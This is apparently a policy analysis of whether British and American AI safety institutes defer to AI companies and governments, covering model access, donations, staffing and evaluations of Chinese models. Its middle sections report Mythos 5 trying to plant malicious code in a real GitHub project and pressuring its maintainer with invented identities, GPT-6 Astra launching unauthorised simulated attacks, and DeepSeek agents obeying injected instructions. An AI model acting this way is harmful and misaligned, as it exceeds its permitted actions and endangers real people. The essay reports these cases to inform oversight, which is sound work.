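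By then the American government had begun to decide who could use those models. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. In response, the company cut off every customer. After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations, reportedly more than 100. He wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the US government on protocols and standards and releases", according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June.

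On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than its general products, and offered it only to approved partners. It did not give the model to the UK institute, an omission the Financial Times reported about a week later. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed British officials' concern about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer, according to LBC.

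In a letter to the Business and Trade Committee that month, Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and that its "trusted relationships" let it test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps" (quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). This is a reasonable defence if Mythos 5.1 was only a small improvement on Mythos 5, but the institute could not check that without testing the model.

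On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said that the government wanted to secure American systems first, "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard.

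The Telegraph then reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) covered the news on 11 October. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the change. On 12 October he said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not say that it had received Mythos 5.1. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he also credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and technology executives to talk.

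The 17 days often cited in accounts of this episode are the time between the two newspaper reports, on 24 September and 11 October. The White House may have made its request earlier. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 41 days when Narayan spoke, and ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything else, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports.

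### What the companies chose and what Washington asked

Some of the coverage treated the episode as a snub by the companies. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* said instead that the White House's request had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Neither account is certain. Anthropic withheld the model more than three weeks before anyone reported a request, but if the official was right that this was standing policy, the company may have known about it in August.

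Anthropic's announcement supports a mixed explanation. It said the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to other partners at home and abroad. Anthropic had been under an export order two months earlier and had promised to work with the government on releases, so it had strong reasons to be careful even without a new instruction. Yet OpenAI let the UK institute test GPT-6 Astra the same week. Either the US government had already finished with Astra, it had not objected, or OpenAI felt freer to act. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

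Anthropic was legally required to obey the government's order in June, whereas in September the White House only made a request. The companies could in theory have refused it, but the June order had shown what the government could do next. On the evidence, Anthropic probably made its own decision on Mythos 5.1, though under heavy pressure. There is less evidence about OpenAI, which declined to comment.

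The UK institute, already accused of having to please the companies, now has a reason to please the American government too. Good relations with Anthropic cannot get it a model that Washington wants to hold back. Narayan came close to admitting this when Bloomberg asked how long the new arrangement would last. He said that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about whether any outcome would last.

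Access is voluntary on paper in the United States, but a company has more to fear from refusing there than in Britain, because it would have to consider how the Commerce Department, which runs the US centre, might respond. The US centre therefore has less reason than its British counterpart to flatter companies. In late June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with restricted access, and the government vetted its customers one by one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the process was not quite what his company thought "optimal".

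### Whether the institutes go easy on the models they get

The evidence for leniency is mostly indirect. The public learned about the missing Mythos 5.1 tests from a newspaper, and de Zoete defended the institute's relationships in the letter but did not criticise Anthropic. An institute that did not depend on voluntary access might have announced the gap itself on launch day.

Short tests also favour the companies, whatever the testers intend. According to MLex, the institute argued in August 2026 that developers and policymakers who use cheaper evaluations risk underestimating a model's capabilities, which could distort release decisions. Too little time has much the same effect as too little money, because testers try fewer prompts and drop the longest tasks. A company that sets the deadline can make its model look safer without asking anyone to change a result. Outsiders can't tell how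 often this happens, because the institute does not normally publish how long it had with each model.

Unpublished results are the other reason for suspicion. The institute tested models for two years before it published its first overall account of trends, and the US centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), critics worried that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Such deference could explain the centre's silence, but so could a White House effort to control what it says, or the loss of the director and some staff from a small office.

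The evidence that the institute is not lenient is more specific. On 28 September, four days after the news of the White House's request, the AI Security Institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. This was a particularly bad time for an institute dependent on voluntary access to annoy an American company. OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra before release later that autumn, so the institute did not lose its access over the critical report.

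The findings on Mythos 5 that the institute and Anthropic published in October are stronger still. During a cyber evaluation in July, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real project on the code-sharing site GitHub and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found that Mythos 5 often continued even after being told that its target was a real person outside the test. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The attack failed, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards it uses on its general products.

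The incident embarrassed the testers as well, since it happened during the institute's own testing. The institute published an incident report and, on 1 October, an account of how it had tightened the security of its evaluations and what work remained. A body that cared mainly about its reputation with ministers and companies would have had good reason to keep the matter private.

Anthropic is unlikely to have withheld Mythos 5.1 to punish the British institute, because it withheld the model from every organisation outside the United States. The timing could still raise suspicion, since the institute had already published a post on the misbehaviour of Mythos 5 when newspapers reported the refusal.

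Companies also have a reason to want hard tests. According to Burges Salmon, the US centre found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker take control of a user's session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed a fix within one business day.

The risk that an institute will defer to a company is therefore greatest after testing, when the institute decides whether to publish a finding the company cannot easily fix, or to advise ministers to delay a release. The institutes' good record of finding flaws is weak evidence of how they will make those decisions.

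### How to tell caution from deference

Some comparisons would help to show whether an institute withholds a result because it would help criminals or because it would annoy a company.

| Situation | What a cautious institute would do | What a deferential institute would do |
|---|---|---|
| A developer has repaired a flaw in a closed model | Publish soon after confirming the repair | Wait until the developer is comfortable, or say nothing |
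| An open-weight model has a flaw that nobody can repair in copies already downloaded | Publish less detail than it would for a closed model | Publish more detail, since no company can cut off access |
| A company declines to supply a model | Say so promptly, since the refusal is of no use to an attacker | Leave it to journalists |

The handling of Mythos 5.1 fits the right-hand column of the last row, although the institute may have kept quiet to help negotiations with Washington rather than to protect Anthropic. The Mythos 5 incident fits the middle column of the first row fairly well, allowing for the three months the full review took. Testing the second row would require a record of what the institute found and left out for both kinds of model, and only somebody inside the government could compile one.

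A parliamentary committee could ask for most of this in private. It would need the dates on which each model arrived, the tests that staff wanted to run but could not, and the drafts that companies saw before publication. If reports regularly became milder after a company had read them, and neither security concerns nor corrections of factual errors explained the changes, that would be good evidence of deference.

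### What compulsory access would change

The European Union has given its AI Office a legal right to access models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and other information it needs to judge compliance. If that is not enough, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model directly or through independent experts. It can ask for access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

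The AI Act also lets the Commission act on the results by requiring a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

These powers are weaker before release, which is when the British tests are most useful. The act mostly does not cover research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so an AI Office inspector could examine a model that Europeans already use much more easily than one that a company is still preparing. A developer can also comply with the law by opening an interface and answering questions, without suggesting where the model's weak points might be.

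The AI Office's failure to get access to Mythos in April is poor evidence that compulsion drives companies away, because the office's enforcement powers did not yet apply. By December 2026 those powers had been in force for only four months, too short a time to show whether the Commission will use them against a developer that resists. A useful test would be a case in which a company refuses to give the AI Office something it already gives the UK institute voluntarily.

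In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding, but the government had not passed a law by December 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for a legal right of access would go further. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government in a letter on the UK Parliament website whether it was considering a statutory duty.

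The main objection to a right of access is that the UK institute could lose more than it gains. Companies now provide model variants without safeguards and engineers' time to explain them, and they might provide less of both if every request came with the threat of a fine. A company could also launch its models in Britain later or not at all. Britain could do little to prevent that, since American companies own nearly all of the leading closed models.

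The risk is real but probably smaller than it sounds. Few companies would give up British customers to avoid a test they already take, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked for compulsory testing. A law could also leave the present arrangements alone and let ministers demand a model only after a company had refused to provide it. The institute would then keep most of the benefits of cooperation, and companies could no longer refuse without consequences. The power would have to cover models that a company uses internally or offers only to selected partners, because otherwise it would not have covered Mythos 5.1.

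Even a good British law could not guarantee access to American models if Washington objected. The law would give a company a reason to refuse if the White House only asked it to hold back a model, as it did in September. But if the Commerce Department issued an export order, as it did in June, an American company would almost certainly obey it and accept a British fine. Only an agreement between the two governments could secure access in that case, and the one that Narayan obtained in October rests, as far as the public knows, on conversations.

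## Whether company money and staff compromise the institutes

AI companies can also influence an institute by giving it money, by supplying or hiring its staff, or through the shares and outside jobs of its leaders and advisers. The best-documented funding is in Britain, where OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon support a research fund that the UK institute runs.

### Who pays for the Alignment Project

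The Alignment Project is a fund that pays outside researchers to work on alignment, or making AI systems behave as intended. By 20 February 2026 new backers had raised its total from about £15 million to £27 million, and the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

| Backer | Known contribution | Share of £27 million |
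|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | 21% |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits | Up to 19%, if the total includes the credits |
| Anthropic | Amount not announced | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Amount not announced | Unknown |
| Public bodies, charities and investors | No breakdown announced | Unknown |

Companies therefore provide at least a fifth of the money. Including all of Amazon's credits raises the share to 39 per cent, before counting anything from Anthropic or Microsoft. The public backers include UK Research and Innovation and the Canadian and Australian institutes. Some of the charitable money also has links to the industry, since Schmidt Sciences gets its funds from Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife Wendy.

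### Who chooses the grants

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Each shortlisted team spent about four weeks improving its plan with a research sponsor assigned by the institute. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the final versions.

The donors may also have had a say in which projects were funded. Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, an independent panel assessed the full applications, but each funder could also "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. The guidance leaves unclear whose view counted if a donor disagreed with the panel. Anthropic and Amazon backed the fund from the start, so they had this right throughout the first round, but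 there is no public evidence that either used it to block a project.

OpenAI, which joined later, said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects that could go ahead. The dates support this, because applications had closed five months earlier and the institute had planned to make its decisions in November. At an average of £450,000 per project, OpenAI's money would pay for about 12 of the 60.

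A donor can affect what academics study without scoring any applications. The companies need alignment research to sell more capable systems, and a fund of this size may draw researchers away from subjects the companies like less. But the institute would probably have chosen alignment anyway, and some of the grants do not fit the companies' plans well. One went to LawZero, a non-profit that wants part of its system to have as little agency as possible, whereas the companies sell agents.

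### Whether the money reaches the testers

There is no public evidence that the Alignment Project pays for the institute's own tests. Its grants go to universities, non-profits and firms outside the institute. The Treasury funds the testing, so the testers would still have their salaries if every corporate donor left the fund. OpenAI's £5.6 million is only about 9 per cent of what the institute was due to get in a single year under its old budget.

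The donation also did not buy silence. Seven months after OpenAI joined the fund, the institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks.

Gifts of computing raise a slightly different problem. Amazon gives credits to grant holders, and Anthropic also supplies computing to the project, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a much larger gift, up to £200 million in model credits, to a different body, Britain's biosecurity programme. Companies value credits at their own prices, so the gift may cost them far less than the headline figure. Credits also tie the recipient to the donor's models, because a laboratory that has built its methods around one model may find it expensive to switch after a dispute. The institute would have the same problem if it accepted credits on that scale for its own tests.

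For now, the donors have little leverage over the institute. In February the institute said a second round of grants would open in the summer, but by August it thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. It gave no reason, but said it expected to run other academic grants.

### Where the staff come from and where they go

The UK's AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees in spring 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute says it has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

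Geoffrey Irving is the clearest example. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the institute. He started in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul commitments, voluntary safety promises that Google and other AI companies made at a summit that May. Irving was therefore helping to word promises that Google would make, having recently worked for its AI laboratory. His experience also made him better able than most civil servants to notice if the wording was too vague to mean anything.

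In Irving's *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026, he announced that he would return to California for family reasons, start a non-profit research organisation and continue to advise the institute. Several other senior people changed jobs:

- Jade Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).
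- Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).
- Antony Declercq, the head of institutional strategy, moved to RAND Europe, a research body. He now studies how voluntary cooperation could develop into enforceable safeguards, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*.

None of the four left for an AI company. Beaumont's successor, Henry de Zoete, had advised the government on technology and founded a consumer start-up. Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, had spent a decade in government departments. The people whose departures from the US centre made news in October 2026 went to the White House.

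These cases are weak evidence about the institutes' other staff, because a junior engineer's departure rarely makes the news. The share of leavers who joined a company whose models they had tested would be more useful. A parliamentary committee could ask the UK institute for that figure without naming anybody.

The companies can afford to hire testers. Fortune (2025) reported that they were using "sky-high pay" and strict non-compete clauses to keep their researchers, but they often lose them anyway. In July 2026 Google lost the prominent researcher Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A government institute cannot outbid companies that hire researchers away from Google, so it has to recruit people who care about something besides pay. Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team,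 chose it over a technology job in San Francisco.

The pay gap could make a tester reluctant to annoy a future employer. But companies also want to hire people who are good at breaking their models, so an ambitious red-teamer has a reason to be thorough. The risk is probably greater for policy staff, because companies may be less willing to hire an official who recommended a law that would be expensive for them to obey.

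### Outside jobs, shares and the rules on them

The most public conflict of interest in 2026 arose when Matt Clifford took a job at Anthropic while chairing another backer of the Alignment Project, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. The science minister gave the timeline in a letter to the Commons science committee (McDonald, 2026). Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, and in August they agreed that he could stay as chair if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. The public learned of the job on 2 September. Four days later Clifford decided to resign, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work.

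The minister let him stay until 6 November for a handover. The conditions included fortnightly reports to the department and a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic. The minister also ordered a review of how his department manages conflicts of interest. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, said that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

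McDonald did not suggest that Clifford had done anything improper, and Clifford did not run the UK institute. But the case shows why recusal, in which an official stays out of certain decisions, works badly for the head of an organisation. A tester who used to work for one developer can work on other companies' models, but a chair can't easily avoid every decision that affects a leading AI company when much of the agency's work concerns AI.

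The Alignment Project's advisers have outside roles as well. The UK government listed Zico Kolter as a professor at Carnegie Mellon, but he also sat on OpenAI's board, as Transformer reported. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, worked at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio advised the project and founded LawZero, which got one of its grants. That is not an industry conflict, and advisers guide the fund's research direction, which is different from voting on applications. But the application guidance has no rule for advisers whose organisations apply, and adding one would be easy.

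Civil servants must declare relevant interests, and Britain's Business Appointment Rules can delay or restrict the jobs senior officials take for up to two years after they leave. Former ministers face similar restrictions. *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles* (Bicer, 2026) reports that the committee that vetted Rishi Sunak's move to Anthropic warned that the appointment could be seen to offer "unfair access and influence" and barred him from lobbying the government for the company. Sunak, who also advises Microsoft, said he would give the earnings to charity.

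American federal law generally forbids officials to work on matters in which they have a financial interest. It also permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on specific matters they handled themselves. The second rule could stop a former tester from arguing with the US centre about a model they had tested, but not from taking a job with the model's developer.

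Shares are a harder problem than jobs because many AI companies are not listed on a stock exchange, so a new recruit may be unable to sell. Suppose a researcher joins an institute with £500,000 of shares in a former employer. A report that lowered the share price by 10 per cent would cost the researcher £50,000. Keeping the researcher away from the former employer's models would not remove the conflict, since bad news about a rival could raise the value of the same shares.

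### Whether governments can do without people from the companies

Defenders of hiring from AI companies usually argue that nobody else knows enough to test a frontier model. Someone who has trained one knows how developers build safeguards, what they leave out when a deadline is close, and which unexpected results are probably errors in the test. A government without such people would be more exposed to information capture, in which a regulator relies on the industry for its understanding of the industry.

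Not every tester needs to have worked at an AI company. Davies came to the institute from Harvard and has helped to break the safeguards of several leading models. Cyber testers can learn their skills in an intelligence agency, and biologists in a laboratory. Company experience matters most for questions about training and alignment, where outsiders have little to examine.

Irving gives evidence for both sides. When he left DeepMind, he expected most of the safety research he cared about to need a company's models and computers. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames "AI lab blinders". In his view, safety teams inside companies consider only a narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink. This is close to what critics mean by cultural capture, but Irving noticed it after moving to government.

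Irving also gives an example of the institute working ahead of the industry. When it began research on AI control, which tries to prevent harm even if a model is untrustworthy, no developer had such protections, so its researchers had to invent defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind, although Irving does not claim the institute's work caused it. So former company staff do not always bring their former employers' priorities with them.

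### How other regulators handle fees and hiring

Other safety regulators have long taken money from the industries they oversee and hired people who understand those industries. The US Food and Drug Administration gets close to half of its budget from industry fees. Drug companies must pay when they apply for approval, but the agency negotiates the fee programme with the industry every five years, including targets for how quickly it reviews new drugs. An AI institute funded this way could come under pressure to accept shorter tests in return for higher fees.

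The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from fees. It stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants and moves them after seven years at most to keep them from becoming too close to the operators. Rotation would also be sensible for the evaluators Dario Amodei wants to place inside AI companies, though seven years would be far too long in an industry that changes this quickly.

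Aviation regulation shows the risk of relying on company staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators later criticised the agency for delegating too much to Boeing. Congress tightened the rules in 2020. Boeing's employees knew the aircraft well, but they worked for the company that wanted it approved. The conflict of interest is weaker when an institute hires a former OpenAI engineer, because the institute pays the engineer's salary.

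All three agencies can refuse an approval or licence, so companies have to deal with them. If the UK and US institutes copied the fees without the powers, a company could stop paying and stop supplying models at the same time.

### Blind pools, cooling-off periods and a clearinghouse

A levy on AI companies, like the one the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests for a regulator, could replace voluntary donations. Each company would pay by a fixed formula, perhaps based on its revenue, into a pool run by somebody other than the testers. If five companies covered the UK institute's old £60 million budget equally, each would pay £12 million a year. The pool could also hide from the testers who had paid what, but with only a few large developers they could easily guess, so the fixed formula would protect them better.

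The institute could fix most of the Alignment Project's problem without a new law by publishing every donation, counting computing credits separately and removing the donors' right to score applications. Some donors might leave if they lost that right.

Cooling-off periods would delay a tester's move to a company. A two-year ban would deter many good recruits, because the institute can't pay them enough to make up for so long out of AI research. A six-month paid break would be more reasonable. At an illustrative $250,000 a year per employee, paying ten leavers for six months would cost $1.25 million, about 11 per cent of the US centre's 2026 budget but 1.6 per cent of the UK institute's old budget. A cheaper rule would let people take the job immediately but forbid them to deal with the institute on their new employer's behalf for a year or two.

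The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, a federal clearinghouse for private auditors. It would accredit the auditors, set minimum standards for them, help to pay for their work from industry fees and decide which auditor examines which company. Developers could no longer choose the auditor most likely to pass them. This goes further than the American system for auditing company accounts, in which a board oversees the auditors but each company still chooses its own.

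There is some evidence that neutral assignment works. Esther Duflo and other economists tested a similar arrangement with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often falsely reported emissions just under the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others check a sample of their measurements. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and those factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that assignment alone would be enough. Measuring pollution is also much easier than judging what an AI model might do.

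The opt-in industry fees are the weakest part of the plan. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out unless customers, insurers or a law demanded an accredited audit. The Federation of American Scientists also overstates the need when it says that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by companies or vendors they select, since government institutes test models too. But many of the institutes' results remain private, and an accredited auditor with a duty to publish could add a good deal.

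Supporters of private auditors argue partly that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. A federal clearinghouse could face the same pressure, because an administration that controlled the assignments could assign a favoured company a lenient auditor. Random assignment would make this harder, but only if there were enough competent auditors to choose from. The auditors would also recruit many of their staff from the AI companies, which could later hire those people back.

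## Whether the institutes promote the industry and bring it public money

Governments set up the institutes to find risks, but critics suspect them of using the institutes to advertise a national industry or to justify spending public money on it.

An institute's findings could support a direct subsidy, such as a grant, a tax break or free computing. They could also influence which supplier a government department chooses, or whether it bars a foreign one. An institute could help with trade promotion by publishing comparisons that make its own country's products look better than a rival's. It could also build confidence in AI, so that more people and firms buy it, whichever company sells it. Outsiders can often check the records of subsidies and contracts, but the effect of confidence is much harder to trace because a firm that adopts a chatbot rarely records that a government test reassured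 it.

### What the American budget promises

The US government lists promotion among the centre's purposes. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asks Congress to more than double the centre's budget to accelerate "global adoption of American AI" and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Gates and Szakal used the same wording in their presentation. OpenAI, which would gain from wider adoption, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

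The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought promotion was weakening regulation. The US centre faces a similar but milder conflict. It doesn't license anything, but its staff still have to report faults in products that their own department wants other countries to buy.

The spending plan is less promotional than the language around it. Of the $16 million increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and the other $5 million for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST wants 34 new posts, 29 of them for scientists, engineers and other technical specialists, including two experts in cyber attack. The rest are for managers and support staff, and none is for trade or marketing.

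Congress would therefore mostly be paying for testers. Officials also write budget requests in terms that the White House likes, so the wording is weak evidence of what the staff do and better evidence of what their superiors can demand from them, for instance when a test result would hurt American sales abroad.

The submission measures success by the number of evaluations the centre publishes. The target for fiscal 2027 is eight if the centre gets the increase and four if it doesn't. The submission sets no minimum for American models, so the centre could meet the target by publishing only evaluations of Chinese ones.

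### The first DeepSeek evaluation

The President's AI Action Plan directed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and the centre released a large one on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

The best American model outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks. One American model cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions, and in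 simulations they sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the report to promote American AI on the day it came out. He said it made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre had been much more careful. It wrote that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that its measurements had known limitations, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

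The press release also listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, alongside performance, cost and security. A buyer cannot judge a model's safety from its market share, but market share matters to a government that wants its own companies to win customers, and the centre's mandate covers it.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who develops open models, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare and pointed out that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. He has an interest in the reputation of open models, but his objection usefully separates two dangers. The centre found that strangers could easily trick DeepSeek's models, which is a good reason not to give one access to a company's email, but it did not find that DeepSeek or the Chinese government could secretly control them. A reader who knew only Lutnick's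 statement, or the description of Chinese models as "adversary AI" reported in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025), could easily have assumed that it had.

The choice of models may also have helped the American side. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but only one of the four American models, gpt-oss, was. NIST's summary gives no separate security figure for gpt-oss, so readers can't tell from it whether gpt-oss resisted attacks as well as the closed models did. If it did, DeepSeek is to blame for its own poor result, but if it didn't, part of the difference is between open and closed models and has little to do with China.

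### Whether later tests were fairer

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, is harder to dismiss as trade promotion. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. The centre put it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These are some of its scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
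|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
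| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The centre calculated the combined score with item response theory, a method for comparing students who sit exams of varying difficulty. The method assigns each AI model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The chance is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty and rises towards 100 per cent as ability increases. On the published scale, every extra 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points gives it about 12 times DeepSeek's odds, so it would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek has a 50 per cent chance of solving.

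The result depends on which tests the centre chose and how much each one counted. The centre gave five subjects equal weight. DeepSeek did well on all three mathematics tests, but together they counted only as much as the single hacking test or the single set of puzzles, where it did badly. The centre also built two of the three tests with the widest gaps. One of the two it built, PortBench, is not public, which prevents developers from training on the questions but also prevents outsiders from checking them. DeepSeek's hacking score was partly an estimate from a sample of the tasks.

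NIST denied choosing the benchmarks for their results and said it had committed to the set in advance. The puzzles also come from an outside body, the ARC Prize Foundation, and DeepSeek trailed there by a similar margin. The centre also reported that V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. Across all seven, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. If the centre had only wanted to help American companies sell their models, it would have had good reason to leave this out, since price is the main attraction of Chinese models.

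The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* still suggested that the centre had "its own political agenda". Its best evidence was that the centre's graph showed the American lead growing, while an index by the private firm Artificial Analysis showed it roughly steady. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported a later estimate by the UK institute that put the gap at four to seven months, which pointed to a shrinking lead.

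The two figures, eight months and four to seven months, are closer than the headlines suggest. They could both be right, because the UK institute compared performance on cyber tasks while the US centre combined five subjects. The disagreement about the trend is more serious, and an outsider could settle more of it if the centre published all its tests.

The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published their assessment in July 2026. On a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built from 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. In the institutes' simulated attack on a corporate network,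 Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

British participation makes it less likely that the US centre bent the results to suit American trade policy, although both governments want to limit their dependence on China. The results would also be an odd way to promote the American models, because higher scores mean that those models would be more dangerous in the hands of a criminal who got past their safeguards. The testers had switched off those safeguards to measure the models' full ability, whereas Kimi K3 helped with attacks without any such change. The institutes did not name the American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), so no company could use the result in its advertising, but readers also could not learn which American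 product was the most capable of breaking into a network.

The centre's tests of Chinese models are therefore mostly believable, and the stronger criticism is about what it publishes. Under its mandate, it publicly names Chinese models and reports their weaknesses, but it mostly gives American developers their results in private and lets them fix the problems. This is reasonable because American companies lend it unreleased models on condition of some confidentiality. Still, a buyer who reads only the published evaluations will learn far more about the faults of Chinese models than about the faults of American ones.

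Some politicians value the evaluations for this reason. In a letter to the White House in June 2026, the Republican senator Ted Budd praised the centre for showing how Chinese models compared with "U.S. offerings" and for helping businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Budd (2026) wanted the administration to let the centre keep publishing, after reports that the centre had been told to stop. The assessment of Kimi K3 came out a month later.

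The centre could answer much of the complaint by publishing the same table for the main American models, by name, once their developers had fixed the worst flaws. The comparison would still help American companies if their models were safer, but customers could see that for themselves.

### Britain's agreements with the companies

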